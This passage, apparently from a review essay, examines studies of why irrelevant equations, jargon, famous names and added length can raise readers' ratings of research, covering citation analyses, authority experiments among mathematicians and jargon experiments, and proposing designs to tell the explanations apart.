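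His other, more basic objection is that most biologists do experiments or fieldwork and may just be less interested in theory. That may be reasonable, since most proposed theories are probably wrong and it makes sense to wait for evidence. In a field with 90 experimenters and 10 theorists, where everyone mostly cites work like their own, a theoretical paper would get few citations even if everyone loved equations. Because theoretical papers also contain the most equations, citation counts can't separate dislike of equations from lack of interest in theory.

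Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, accepted the pattern but blamed the readers. They pointed out that citing a paper needn't mean understanding it, since authors often cite a long string of papers only to show that they know the field. They also disliked the advice to put equations in appendices, where authors have less reason to explain them, reviewers are less likely to check them, and readers are less likely to try to follow them.

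Chitnis and Smith cited a mistake of their own, a model of malaria immunity that Smith and others had described entirely through analogies. They have never managed to describe it formally, and they consider it essentially useless for further work. Leaving mathematics out can also make an argument look better than it is, because nobody can tell exactly what someone is claiming with a vague analogy.

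Fawcett and Higginson replied that they had never wanted to hide the important equations. According to *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015), Fawcett and Higginson would keep in the main text the equations that express a model's assumptions and move only material such as the intermediate steps of a solution. They also said they had found no general aversion to theoretical papers, and called for studies of other fields.

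Kollmer and colleagues took up that suggestion in physics, where readers have plenty of mathematical training. They used the first 1,000 articles in each of two volumes of Physical Review Letters, from 2005 and 2010. The journal limits papers to about four pages and has no appendices, which makes the papers easier to compare. When they grouped the papers as Fawcett and Higginson had done for illustration, those with more equations had slightly fewer citations. Kollmer and colleagues dismissed the decrease because it was well within the error bars, and it seemed to vanish with finer groups.

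But Higginson and Fawcett (2016) pointed out in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that those error bars showed standard deviations, which do not shrink as the number of papers grows. They ran their original type of analysis on the physics data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Their supplementary *Statistical Analysis of the Effect of Equations on Citations* (2016) gives an interval of 2% to 10% for this reduction, based on 1,906 papers.

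A difference like this would be almost impossible to see on Kollmer and colleagues' charts. The papers averaged about 31 citations, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a 6% difference is about 2 citations. However, the average for a group of 400 papers is uncertain by only about 45/√400, or 2.25 citations, and a model that uses all 1,906 papers can be more precise. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, repeated that the data were too noisy to show a clear negative trend. But a large enough sample can reveal a trend in noisy data, so Higginson and Fawcett have the better argument on the narrow question of whether the physics data contain one.

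The trend doesn't show how removing equations from a paper would affect its citations. Higginson and Fawcett calculate that 45 fairly well-cited physics papers with many equations would have gained 476 citations if their authors had halved the density, which assumes the correlation is entirely causal. In Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016), Kollmer objected that theoretical and experimental fields differ in size, which could produce the same correlation. Gibbons had raised much the same problem about biology, and a better statistical model of the same citations doesn't remove it. Researchers could remove it with an experiment, by writing two versions of the same paper, one with the intermediate steps in the text and one with them in an appendix, and seeing which version people read and use.

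### Rating a paper highly and not using it

These findings and Eriksson's could both be right, even if equations do put biologists off. They appear to conflict because an equation made research look slightly better to many readers in his experiment, while journal papers with more equations received less attention.

The biologists could choose what to read, whereas Eriksson's participants had agreed to judge two short abstracts. An equation at the end of an abstract takes only a few seconds to read or skip. A biologist can put a paper aside after a glance, without forming much of an opinion about its quality. Fawcett suggested something similar to Physics World, saying that even distinguished physicists need time to work through a technical article and may skip those that take too much effort.

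A paper with many equations can impress its readers more and still be cited less, because fewer people read it. As an invented example, suppose 100 biologists come across a paper. If it has few equations, 40 of them read it and 20 of those cite it. If it has many, only 24 read it, but they are more impressed and 14 of them cite it. The share of readers who cite the paper rises from 50% to 58%, but total citations fall by 30%.

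To test a theoretical prediction, a field biologist has to work out what the model assumes, whether those assumptions fit the animals in question, and what to measure to find out if the model is wrong. Someone who cannot follow the equations may believe that the paper is excellent and still not know how to use it, and would naturally cite an experiment instead.

The studies also used mathematics differently. Most of the equations in the biology papers were presumably there because the models needed them, and dense papers had more than one on every page. Eriksson added a single equation that was irrelevant to the research. A little mathematics might make a text look serious while a lot makes it hard to read, but these two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

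Eriksson's task is probably the better guide to readers who only have to form an opinion. A biologist who tries to use a model will often discover that they have misunderstood it or that it doesn't apply, but someone who reads about a theorem in a magazine and decides the argument sounds rigorous may never use the theorem in a way that would expose a mistake.

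## The reader's mathematical training

Eriksson's equation impressed people in the humanities and social sciences more than scientists. He presumed this was because people without mathematical skills find it hard to judge such an equation for themselves, but he had not tested that explanation. If training does protect readers, it could do so in several ways that lead to different predictions.

### What training might do

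Mathematical training could help readers see that the equation is meaningless. If it does, they should rate the abstract lower, or at least no higher, with the equation than without it, and they should be able to explain what is wrong if asked. A relevant equation might still raise their ratings.

Mathematical training might instead make notation so familiar that it no longer impresses readers. Equations should then have little effect on their ratings, whether relevant or not, and they might not even notice when an equation is meaningless.

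Training could also change what readers expect of a good abstract. According to Eriksson, reviewers in pure mathematics rarely tolerate a sentence whose meaning is obscure, while reviewers in some other disciplines do. A mathematician might therefore mark the abstract down for not explaining its symbols. Explaining them should remove the penalty, even if the equation is still irrelevant. An equally able engineer who is used to seeing unexplained formulas in abstracts might not mark it down.

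Readers need little mathematics to see that Eriksson's equation is meaningless. A mathematician who read only the abstract couldn't rule out that the full paper explained the symbols. A better clue is that the abstract, which is about food-sharing, suddenly mentions unrelated "sequential effects", and any careful reader could notice that. Perhaps mathematical training mainly gives readers the confidence to blame the author when a formula makes no sense.

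### People choose their fields

Comparing degree fields can't show which of these explanations is right, or even that training matters. People who like mathematics are more likely to study physics, and equations may have impressed them less even before university. Fields also teach students things other than mathematics, such as what a respectable paper looks like. Eriksson called for research on whether more mathematical training reduces the effect when everything else is equal. He took some encouragement from the finding that irrelevant neuroscience did not impress neuroscience experts, but those experts had also chosen their field, so their training may not be the reason.

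Hayn-Leichsenring, Vartanian and Chatterjee (2021), in *The role of expertise in the aesthetic evaluation of mathematical equations*, had the same difficulty. They asked 20 people who were studying or had studied mathematics, and 20 students without advanced training in it, to sort 64 equations from least to most aesthetic. Fourteen of the mathematicians said they had judged the equations by meaning, compared with 7 of the others. But 5 of the mathematicians were women, compared with 12 of the others, so the groups differed in at least one way that mathematical training had not caused. Both groups preferred equations they already knew, which suggests that unfamiliar notation is not attractive in itself. However, a reader could find an equation ugly and still take it as a sign of serious research.

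### Mathematicians and famous names

If enough training made people judge mathematics purely on its content, research mathematicians should not be influenced by who wrote an argument. Education researchers had disagreed about whether they are, relying mostly on introspection and history. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*.

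The first experiment had 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 second- and third-year undergraduates at three highly ranked British universities. Each participant read three arguments and rated how persuasive each one was on a slider from 0% to 100%. For each argument, a random half of the participants saw who had written it or which textbook it came from.

One argument gave heuristic reasons, short of a proof, for the conjecture that a million sevens occur in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. The digits of π seem to behave like random digits, and an endless random sequence should eventually contain such a run. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote the argument.

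Another argument was a picture by J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated number theorist and analyst. He offered it as the only proof needed for the theorem that repeatedly applying a certain kind of function to its own output gives results that always approach a value the function leaves unchanged.

The last was an ordinary proof from an undergraduate textbook that the nth prime number, $p_n$, is never larger than $2^{2^{n-1}}$. The first four primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the corresponding limits are 2, 4, 16 and 256. To get from the first k primes to the next one, multiply them together and add 1. Some prime divides the result, and it can't be any of the first k, because each of those leaves a remainder of 1. The next prime is therefore no larger than the result, so if the first k primes are within their limits,

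$$p_{k+1}\le p_1p_2\cdots p_k+1\le 2^{1+2+4+\cdots+2^{k-1}}+1=2^{2^k-1}+1\le 2^{2^k}.$$

A mathematician can check every step of this in a minute or two.

The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, another famous mathematician. The third, with 214 mathematicians, used the textbook proof again but changed the question, because some participants seemed to have interpreted it differently from others. One had given Gowers's argument 2%, saying a journal should reject it for lack of rigour, while another had given it 80% and said it would be surprising if the claim were false. The new question was how persuaded participants were that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument.

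The mean ratings below come from Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Argument | Readers | Mean without source | Mean with source | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (Gowers) | Mathematicians, experiment 1 | 35.8 | 45.9 | 10.1 (1 to 19) | 0.33 |
| | Mathematicians, experiment 2 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 12.2 (−1 to 26) | 0.43 |
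| | Mathematicians, experiment 3 | 24.2 | 35.8 | 11.6 (3 to 20) | 0.37 |
| | Students, experiment 1 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 4.7 (−4 to 13) | 0.16 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | Mathematicians, experiment 1 | 36.1 | 53.4 | 17.3 (7 to 27) | 0.50 |
| | Mathematicians, experiment 2 | 39.8 | 63.5 | 23.7 (7 to 40) | 0.73 |
| | Mathematicians, experiment 3 | 36.2 | 47.6 | 11.4 (2 to 21) | 0.33 |
| | Students, experiment 1 | 40.8 | 34.3 | −6.5 (−16 to 3) | −0.21 |
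| Proof (textbook) | Mathematicians, experiment 1 | 82.2 | 80.3 | −1.9 (−11 to 8) | −0.06 |
| | Mathematicians, experiment 3 | 90.4 | 83.9 | −6.5 (−14 to 1) | −0.25 |
| | Students, experiment 1 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 0.9 (−8 to 9) | 0.03 |
| Proof (Pólya) | Mathematicians, experiment 2 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 0.0 (−16 to 16) | 0.00 |

A famous name made the heuristic argument and the picture more persuasive to mathematicians in all three experiments, even when they were asked to consider only the argument. This surprised many of the participants who later asked about the study. The evidence that students responded to names is weaker. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that Gowers's name raised the ratings of students and mathematicians taken together, but the increase among students alone could easily be due to chance.

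To explain the pattern, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that an argument's source matters only if the argument leaves the reader uncertain. A mathematician who has checked a proof and found it sound doesn't need to consider the author's reputation. But a mathematician who is unsure how much weight to give a picture may reason that Littlewood would have known if there were a counterexample. The students seem to have been less uncertain about the picture, because many had learned that pictures don't count as proofs. Students made this point in 13 of their 36 comments on the picture, compared with 2 of the mathematicians' 35.

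The proofs already had ratings of around 80 or 90, which left little room for an increase, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Naming Gowers closed about 16% of the gap between the original rating and 100 in each experiment, and naming Littlewood closed more. A similar effect on the proofs would have added roughly 2 to 5 points. Instead, in the three comparisons among mathematicians combined, naming a proof's source lowered its rating by about 4 points, with a confidence interval from about −10 to 1.

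The model's main weakness is that Inglis and Mejia-Ramos never measured uncertainty. They inferred it from the ratings and from comments left by only about a fifth of participants. Without Littlewood's name, students and mathematicians gave his picture fairly similar ratings, 41 and 36, so the claim that the students were more certain depends almost entirely on the comments. Asking people how sure they were of each rating would have been a better test.

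Unlike an irrelevant equation, an author's name may carry real information. But if the model holds for equations too, training protects readers only when it settles their doubts about the argument. Under the model, a name should also matter when a proof is too hard for the reader or the reader doesn't want to make the effort. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did not test this prediction, though lay readers faced with a theorem are usually in one of these situations.

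### Being able to check and checking

People trained in mathematics seem to read it differently. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked people's eye movements while they decided whether proofs were valid. Beginning undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features than research mathematicians did, which suggests that they paid less attention to the logic. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

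Those participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, which is not how people normally read an abstract. The study by Augusteijn and colleagues, in which a larger sample slightly raised ratings of a psychology abstract, also tested how readers respond to mistakes when nobody mentions them. About half of its 800 participants (687 academics and 113 students) saw an abstract with statistics that contradicted each other.

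The abstract reported that a stressful test raised women's anxiety more than men's. It gave a t value, which compares the size of a difference with the variation expected by chance, and a p value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real difference. The t value was 2.33 or 2.40, depending on the sample size. The p value was given as .01 in one version and as less than .001 in the other, though a p value that low would require a t value above 3. Psychologists learn these tests as students, and many know that a t value of about 2 is only just significant at the usual .05 level.

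The error had no detectable effect on ratings. The estimated effect was 0.002 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.20. Augusteijn and colleagues also asked participants to name the three aspects of the abstract that had most influenced their rating, and only 3 of the 393 who had seen the error mentioned it.

More than three people may have noticed the error. Each participant could name only three aspects, and might reasonably have thought the error was minor because the result was significant either way. The version without the error was also an imperfect comparison. Its p value of .01 is correct for a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but the more common two-tailed test gives .02. A careful reader could therefore have queried both versions.

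Still, the same participants said afterwards that reporting statistics without errors was very important, rating it 6.07 out of 7 on average. They rated a large sample only 4.45, although sample size was the feature that affected their ratings. This is most likely because readers can see a sample size at a glance but have to compare two numbers to notice an inconsistent p value. Participants also rated the importance of complex statistical analyses low, at 3.06, but their other answers matched their ratings so poorly that this is weak evidence that complicated mathematics doesn't impress them.

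### Measuring skill directly

A test of mathematical skill would be more informative than a degree, because skill with numbers varies a good deal among historians and among chemists. Web and PubMed searches found no study that tested readers' skill and then showed them a meaningless equation. Related research uses tests of numeracy, the ability to understand and reason with numbers and basic probability.

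In that research, more numerate people usually show less bias. Zhu and Feldman repeated four earlier experiments with 860 Americans on Mechanical Turk. More numerate people were less affected by framing, such as whether a test score is given as the percentage of right answers or of wrong ones. It was less clear whether numeracy changes how people respond to "5 out of 100" as opposed to "5%". Peer Community In, a reviewing service for researchers, describes the result of the main analysis on that question as inconclusive. Perrin (2024) studied how 200 people respond to ordinary science news, such as health stories from CNN, and found fewer biased judgments among the more numerate participants.

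People may not apply their mathematical skill evenly, though. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) reviews conflicting studies on whether numerate people judge evidence more fairly when they already hold an opinion. Some studies found that they were better at finding reasons to keep the opinion, while others found no effect or the opposite. A skilled reader might examine an equation closely only when it supports an unwelcome conclusion.

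These are also correlations, and numerate people differ from others in education, interests and other ways. Testing skill within one field would at least hold the field's norms roughly constant. If adding a formula raised ratings less among the more skilled sociologists than among their colleagues, norms would be a less likely explanation of Eriksson's result. But the more skilled sociologists might also be the ones who were always sceptical of formulas.

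To isolate the effect of mathematical training, researchers would have to assign it at random. *Improving numeracy through values affirmation enhances decision and STEM outcomes* (Peters, Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that came close. All the participants were taking a statistics course, and a randomly chosen group also did an exercise in which they affirmed their personal values. By the end of the nine-week study, that group was more numerate and had better financial literacy. The researchers randomized only the exercise, not the course, but the study shows that an experiment can raise adults' numeracy and then test for effects on other outcomes.

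A university could test whether mathematical training weakens the nonsense math effect by offering a mathematics course to humanities students and, if too many applied, drawing lots for the places. The remaining applicants could take an equally long course in another subject and study the mathematics later. Before they did, both groups would rate abstracts as Eriksson's participants did. If the course reduced the average rating advantage from 6.6 points (the figure for the humanities and social sciences) to zero, about 160 students in each group would give an 80% chance of a significant difference. If it only halved the advantage, which seems more realistic for a single course, each group would need about 640 students for the same chance.

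The course might work by changing students' skills, their awe of notation or their expectations. To distinguish these, the researchers would also want several versions of the abstracts, with relevant and irrelevant equations and explained and unexplained symbols. They could warn half of the students in each group that some abstracts contained a sentence that didn't belong. If the course helped only the warned students, it would have taught them to recognise a meaningless equation but not to look for one.

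## Why an equation might raise ratings

Eriksson presumed that people without mathematical skills can't judge an equation for themselves. That could explain why they didn't rate the abstract lower for containing nonsense, but not why they rated it higher, since they could just as well have ignored the equation.

An equation might raise ratings for at least four reasons. Readers may mistake obscurity for depth, or assume that the part they don't understand supplies something missing from the rest. They may give credit for extra length or work. They may also treat notation as a mark of serious science without thinking about what it means. More than one of these explanations could be true, and they may vary from reader to reader. Most of the evidence comes from studies of jargon and neuroscience, so it applies to mathematics only by analogy.

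### Taking obscurity for depth

Sperber (2010) argued in *The Guru Effect* that readers of an intellectual guru often take their own failure to understand as a sign of the guru's depth. People normally assume that a writer has a point. If they trust the writer enough, they conclude that a passage they can't follow must be beyond them, whereas they would tell an unknown student to rewrite it. Sperber adds that this overappreciation can keep growing once many people share it. A reader who sees others admiring an obscure text has more reason to think it deep, and then becomes another admirer for others to notice.

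A guru could benefit from a formula that nobody in the audience can read, but Eriksson's participants read anonymous abstracts. For the same effect to occur, they would have had to trust researchers in general. The experiments in which a famous name made mathematical arguments more persuasive to mathematicians show that trust matters when readers are unsure. If Sperber is right, obscurity should also help a trusted author more than an unknown one, but those experiments did not vary how obscure the arguments were.

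Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) reported a small test of this four years before Sperber's article. The participants were 39 Stanford undergraduates who had all read Descartes for a compulsory course. Each read the first paragraph of his fourth Meditation in one of two published translations, one harder to read than the other. Oppenheimer told half of the students that Descartes had written it and the other half that the author was anonymous. They rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. When they thought the author was Descartes, the average was 6.5 for the easier translation and 5.6 for the harder one. For the anonymous author, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0.

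The harder wording lowered Descartes's rating by 0.9 points and the unknown author's by 0.7. The guru effect predicts that Descartes should have lost less than the unknown author, or even gained. This is weak evidence against the effect, because each group had only about ten students. A 95% confidence interval for the change in Descartes's rating, calculated from Oppenheimer's figures, runs from a loss of about 2.1 points to a gain of 0.3. The harder wording may not have hurt his rating, but it probably didn't raise it much.

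The test also has a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Sperber was writing about texts that readers fail to understand, but the harder translation was only somewhat difficult. The students rated its difficulty 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the easier one. Unlike the translation, an equation with undefined symbols can't be understood however hard the reader tries.

### Assuming that the unfamiliar part fills a gap

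A reader may also notice a gap in an argument and assume that the part they can't follow fills it. This idea has the most thorough evidence, though that evidence concerns jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people recruited online.

One of their explanations was meant to explain why scented candles cause bladder cancer. In the circular version, which little more than restates the claim, burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate. In the version with added jargon, it changes "base excision repair", one of the ways cells mend damaged DNA. A reader who doesn't know the term learns nothing from it, but it appears where the explanation should give a mechanism.

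The first three experiments (Studies 1A, 1B and 1C) had about 735 participants each. Study 1A used circular explanations, Study 1B used partial ones, and Study 1C used complete ones that described each step from cause to effect. Every participant read three explanations, each of a different phenomenon: one in plain words, one with jargon added, and one with jargon in place of some of the plain words. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how satisfying and how comprehensible it was.

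| Rating | Explanation | Average in plain words | Change with jargon added | Change with jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| | Partial | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| | Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility | Circular | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| | Partial | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| | Complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

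The changes of 0.10 or less could easily be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made an explanation easier to understand. Replacing plain words with jargon in a circular explanation made it both harder to follow and more satisfying. Still, circular explanations with added jargon averaged only about 3.5 for satisfaction, less than partial or complete explanations in plain words.

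Study 2A, with 1,014 people, included both circular and complete explanations, and participants also rated how much each one had gaps. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but made no detectable difference for complete ones (−0.04). It also made people see fewer gaps, especially in the circular explanations.

Study 2B scrambled the letters of the technical terms, so that "hydrolysis" became "dryholysis", to test whether participants had learned something from the real words. The 509 participants still found circular explanations with these made-up words about 0.4 points more satisfying than plain ones. That is half the increase for real jargon in Study 2A. Different people took part in the two studies, but real terms may raise ratings a bit more because readers recognise parts of them, such as the word "repair". Study 2C removed such clues and presented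 the explanations as social media posts to 1,012 people, and the increase was about 0.3 points. Each participant rated just one post, so the increase didn't come from comparing a plain explanation with one containing jargon, a possibility that Eriksson's design leaves open.

According to Cruz and Lombrozo's analysis, the drop in perceived gaps accounts for nearly all of the increase in Studies 2B and 2C, and for more than half of it in Study 2A. This result is less impressive than it sounds because participants rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other on the same page, and someone with a vaguely good impression of an explanation would probably answer both questions favourably.

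Studies 3A and 3B were better tests because they were designed to expose the gaps. In Study 3A, 1,026 people rated explanations, had to answer a follow-up question, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, and then rated the explanations again. The answer was in the complete explanations but not the circular ones. In Study 3B, 512 people read circular explanations, tried to explain the same phenomena in their own words, and rated the originals again. The figures below follow from the coefficients that Cruz and Lombrozo report for circular explanations.

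| Exercise | Advantage of jargon before | Advantage of jargon after | Change in satisfaction with jargon | Change in satisfaction without jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a follow-up question (3A) | 0.95 | 0.54 | −0.22 | +0.19 |
| Explaining it oneself (3B) | 1.08 | 0.53 | −0.42 | +0.13 |

Both exercises removed roughly half of the advantage, but in Study 3A nearly half of that reduction came from people becoming more satisfied with the plain explanations. It isn't obvious why failing to answer a question would make a circular explanation seem better. Neither study had a group who rated the explanations twice without the exercise, so the advantage might have shrunk somewhat anyway, for instance because people forgot which explanation had contained jargon. The drop of 0.42 in Study 3B is harder to dismiss.

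In Study 3B, people also rated how well they could explain each phenomenon to somebody else. They were more confident after reading jargon, and their confidence fell by 0.42 points after they tried to explain. Cruz and Lombrozo excluded participants who had, for example, copied from the internet or refused to answer. The remaining 374 used jargon in only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading it.

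In Study 4, 421 new people rated the explanations the 374 had written. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after plain texts, while those that dropped it scored only 0.14 higher, which could be chance. The people who remembered the jargon may also have written better explanations in other ways. The writers underestimated their own explanations whether or not they had read jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make them overestimate.

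Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that formulas could play a similar role, but they did not test any. It is also unclear whether Eriksson's abstracts had a gap for the equation to fill. The food-sharing abstract arguably did. It reported that most of the findings didn't fit the insurance explanation, so a reader might want another one, and a mathematical model sounds like it could provide it. The abstract about ex-prisoners raised no such question. If readers were filling gaps, the equation should have helped the food-sharing abstract more, but we can't tell from Eriksson's data whether it did.

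### Credit for length or extra work

Eriksson's added sentence also made the abstract longer. The original 2008 neuroscience experiment had the same problem, because its explanations with irrelevant neuroscience were always longer than those without it.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effect of neuroscience from the effect of length by using short and long explanations of four psychological findings, with and without neuroscience. The researchers lengthened the explanations without neuroscience with psychological wording that contributed nothing. The abstract gives 322 participants for this study, but the groups listed in the method section add up to 381. Each participant rated four explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying).

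Long explanations had an average rating of 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. So length and neuroscience each raised ratings by about 0.2 points, and neither effect explained the other. Both effects were small compared with the 0.7-point difference between good and circular explanations, and each had a margin of error of about 0.2.

The effect of neuroscience also varied between the four findings. It was clearly positive for two, close to zero for another, and slightly negative for the last, though that could be chance. If somebody had tested only one finding, as Eriksson tested only one equation, their conclusion would have depended on which one they picked.

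In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor kept length almost constant instead. They wrote explanations of 24 findings from six fields, and the versions for each finding differed in length by no more than four words. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see other males. Some versions ended with a sentence linking aggression to testosterone, which the researchers had checked with experts to ensure it explained nothing further. Among 259 participants, irrelevant detail of this kind raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26 on the same scale from −3 to 3, an increase that length can't explain.

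Besides adding length, though, Eriksson's sentence mentioned extra work, and readers could have given credit for that. Weisberg and her co-authors describe an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) that counts somewhat against this explanation. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings but irrelevant social psychology did not, and readers who reward any extra contribution should have rewarded both. But perhaps the social psychology seemed more obviously out of place.

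### Notation as a mark of science

People who lack the time, interest or knowledge to examine an argument often judge it by features they can see at a glance, such as the author's job title or the number of references. Notation could work the same way. Equations are common in physics and engineering, so a reader may see one and conclude that the work is serious, without feeling that the text had a gap or being baffled by it.

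Two other experiments by Weisberg and colleagues are consistent with this account. In one, 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly. They usually chose the good one, except when the bad one mentioned neuroscience and the good one didn't. In the other, 159 people rated explanations that used either technical terms such as "fMRI imaging" or plain references to the brain such as "brain scans", and the ratings did not differ. If readers were impressed because they couldn't understand the terms, "fMRI imaging" should have raised ratings more, although 159 people may be too few to detect a modest difference.

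The prestige of neuroscience may partly explain why irrelevant detail can raise ratings. When Hopkins and colleagues asked participants how rigorous, difficult and prestigious various sciences were, neuroscience ranked above even physics. In their main experiment, irrelevant detail clearly raised ratings in psychology, where the detail came from neuroscience. It raised them less in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, where the detail came from psychology, ratings fell from 1.13 to 0.90.

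Hopkins and colleagues concluded that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. That preference wouldn't explain Eriksson's result very well, since his equation doesn't describe a smaller part of anything. Prestige applies more naturally to mathematics, but Hopkins and colleagues did not test mathematical detail.

In Study 2A of the jargon experiments, jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo reasonably conclude that an impression of expertise isn't enough to make an explanation satisfying. It could still have raised the ratings in Eriksson's study, which asked about the quality of the research, because that depends partly on the researchers' competence. A participant who thought "these people can do mathematics" had a reason to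 give a higher rating even if the abstract had no gaps. So jargon and equations might work in the same way and still give different results, because participants were asked different questions.

There is little evidence from actual formulas. Weisberg and colleagues cite Eriksson as showing that mathematical jargon makes science seem better because it signals quality, but his experiment showed only that ratings rose. The chemical formula in the cold drug experiment would be a second case if that result were more reliable. Ordinary numbers may also work as cues. The sample size seems to have done so for the psychologists who rated an abstract, but a large sample is a real merit, so this doesn't show that an irrelevant number would have impressed them.

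### Why the difficulty doesn't lower the ratings

All of these explanations face the objection that equations are hard to read. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a text its processing fluency, and fluent texts usually make a better impression. Newman (2018) considers it well established that small obstacles to understanding lower people's impressions of both a message and its source. Schwarz (2023) points out that ease can be a useful guide to an argument's quality, because people process material more easily when it is coherent and fits what they know than when it contradicts itself. If fluency were all that mattered, Eriksson's equation should have lowered the ratings.

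Oppenheimer's other experiments are the usual evidence for this. He polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether such language has that effect.

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 undergraduates each read an excerpt from an application for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the versions with every third one replaced averaged −0.17, and the versions with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

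Replacing words with longer ones by rule is likely to produce bad English as well as difficult English. In the third experiment, Oppenheimer therefore did the reverse and put shorter words into the abstract of a sociology dissertation. If swapping words by rule spoils a text, the simplified abstract should have made its author seem less intelligent. Instead, readers of the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.26 for readers of the original.

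The results are less certain than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports the effect of difficulty in the first two experiments as significant at the .05 level, but his figures give p values of about .09 for the application essays and .06 for the Descartes translations. In the third experiment, the p value is almost exactly .05. A test for a steady decline across the three versions of the application essays gives a p value of about .04, and the effect is in the same direction in all three experiments. Difficult wording probably does lower ratings, but the estimates of how much are unreliable.

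Readers may also expect some kinds of text to be difficult. Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson (2011), in an abstract quoted in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), report three studies in which they made a text harder to read through its font or through the reader's facial expression. People thought better of the hard-to-read text if they believed that its source aimed to inform them than if they believed it aimed to entertain them. (The blogger was trying to decide whether Galak and Nelson's own prose was opaque enough to be believed.)

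This finding compares two sources of a difficult text, so it doesn't show that difficulty makes informative writing look better, though it is often taken to. The result would be the same if difficulty seriously harmed a funny column and slightly harmed a scientific report. Showing that difficulty helps would require comparing a difficult report with an easy one. Even if difficulty only does less harm to informative writing, that is relevant here, because Eriksson's participants were judging research and may have been quite tolerant of an equation. More generally, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that the effect of ease depends on what people expect, what they believe about effort, and what they want to know.

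Oppenheimer found something similar in his last experiment. When the text was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the author, people overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the author more favourably. Readers who blame a difficult equation on their own poor schooling might do the same, but this is only a guess, since he did not use equations.

A simpler answer is that Oppenheimer made whole passages harder to read, while Eriksson added one sentence to an otherwise unchanged abstract. In the jargon experiments, satisfaction fell by 0.39 points when jargon replaced plain words in a complete explanation, much as Oppenheimer would predict. When Cruz and Lombrozo added the same sort of jargon but kept the plain words, satisfaction barely changed (−0.08), even though people found the text harder to understand. Readers can likewise skip an added equation and still follow the abstract.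 Difficulty may therefore have lowered ratings only slightly in Eriksson's experiment, and even a weak reason to be impressed could have outweighed it. Replacing a verbal argument with a page of symbols might not have the same result.

### Telling the explanations apart

Of these experiments, only Eriksson's added irrelevant mathematics to a text, and its result fits all four explanations. The gap-filling explanation has the best evidence, but that evidence covers only jargon, and mostly comes from explanations much worse than anything in his abstracts. The idea that notation is a mark of science may better fit a question about research quality. The guru effect is the least plausible explanation for his result because the abstracts had no named author, though it could matter when a famous person presents a theorem.

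Researchers could test these explanations by writing two versions of a text, one with a step missing and one with the step supplied, and attributing each either to a respected expert or to nobody in particular. Different readers would see the text with no addition, a short familiar formula, an unreadable equation, or an equally long sentence about irrelevant interviews. The table lists one prediction unique to each explanation and two predictions about difficulty.

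| What readers might be doing | Prediction | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Taking obscurity for depth | The unreadable equation helps more than the familiar formula, but only if the reader trusts the author | Two translations of Descartes, with 39 students |
| Assuming the equation fills a gap | The equation helps the text with a missing step but not the complete one, and helps less once readers have tried to explain the argument themselves | Real and made-up jargon |
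| Giving credit for length or extra work | The sentence about interviews helps as much as the equation | Psychological explanations and peer reviews |
| Treating notation as a mark of science | The familiar formula helps as much as the unreadable equation, even in the complete text, and both help most when readers are in a hurry | Mainly neuroscience, and one chemical formula |
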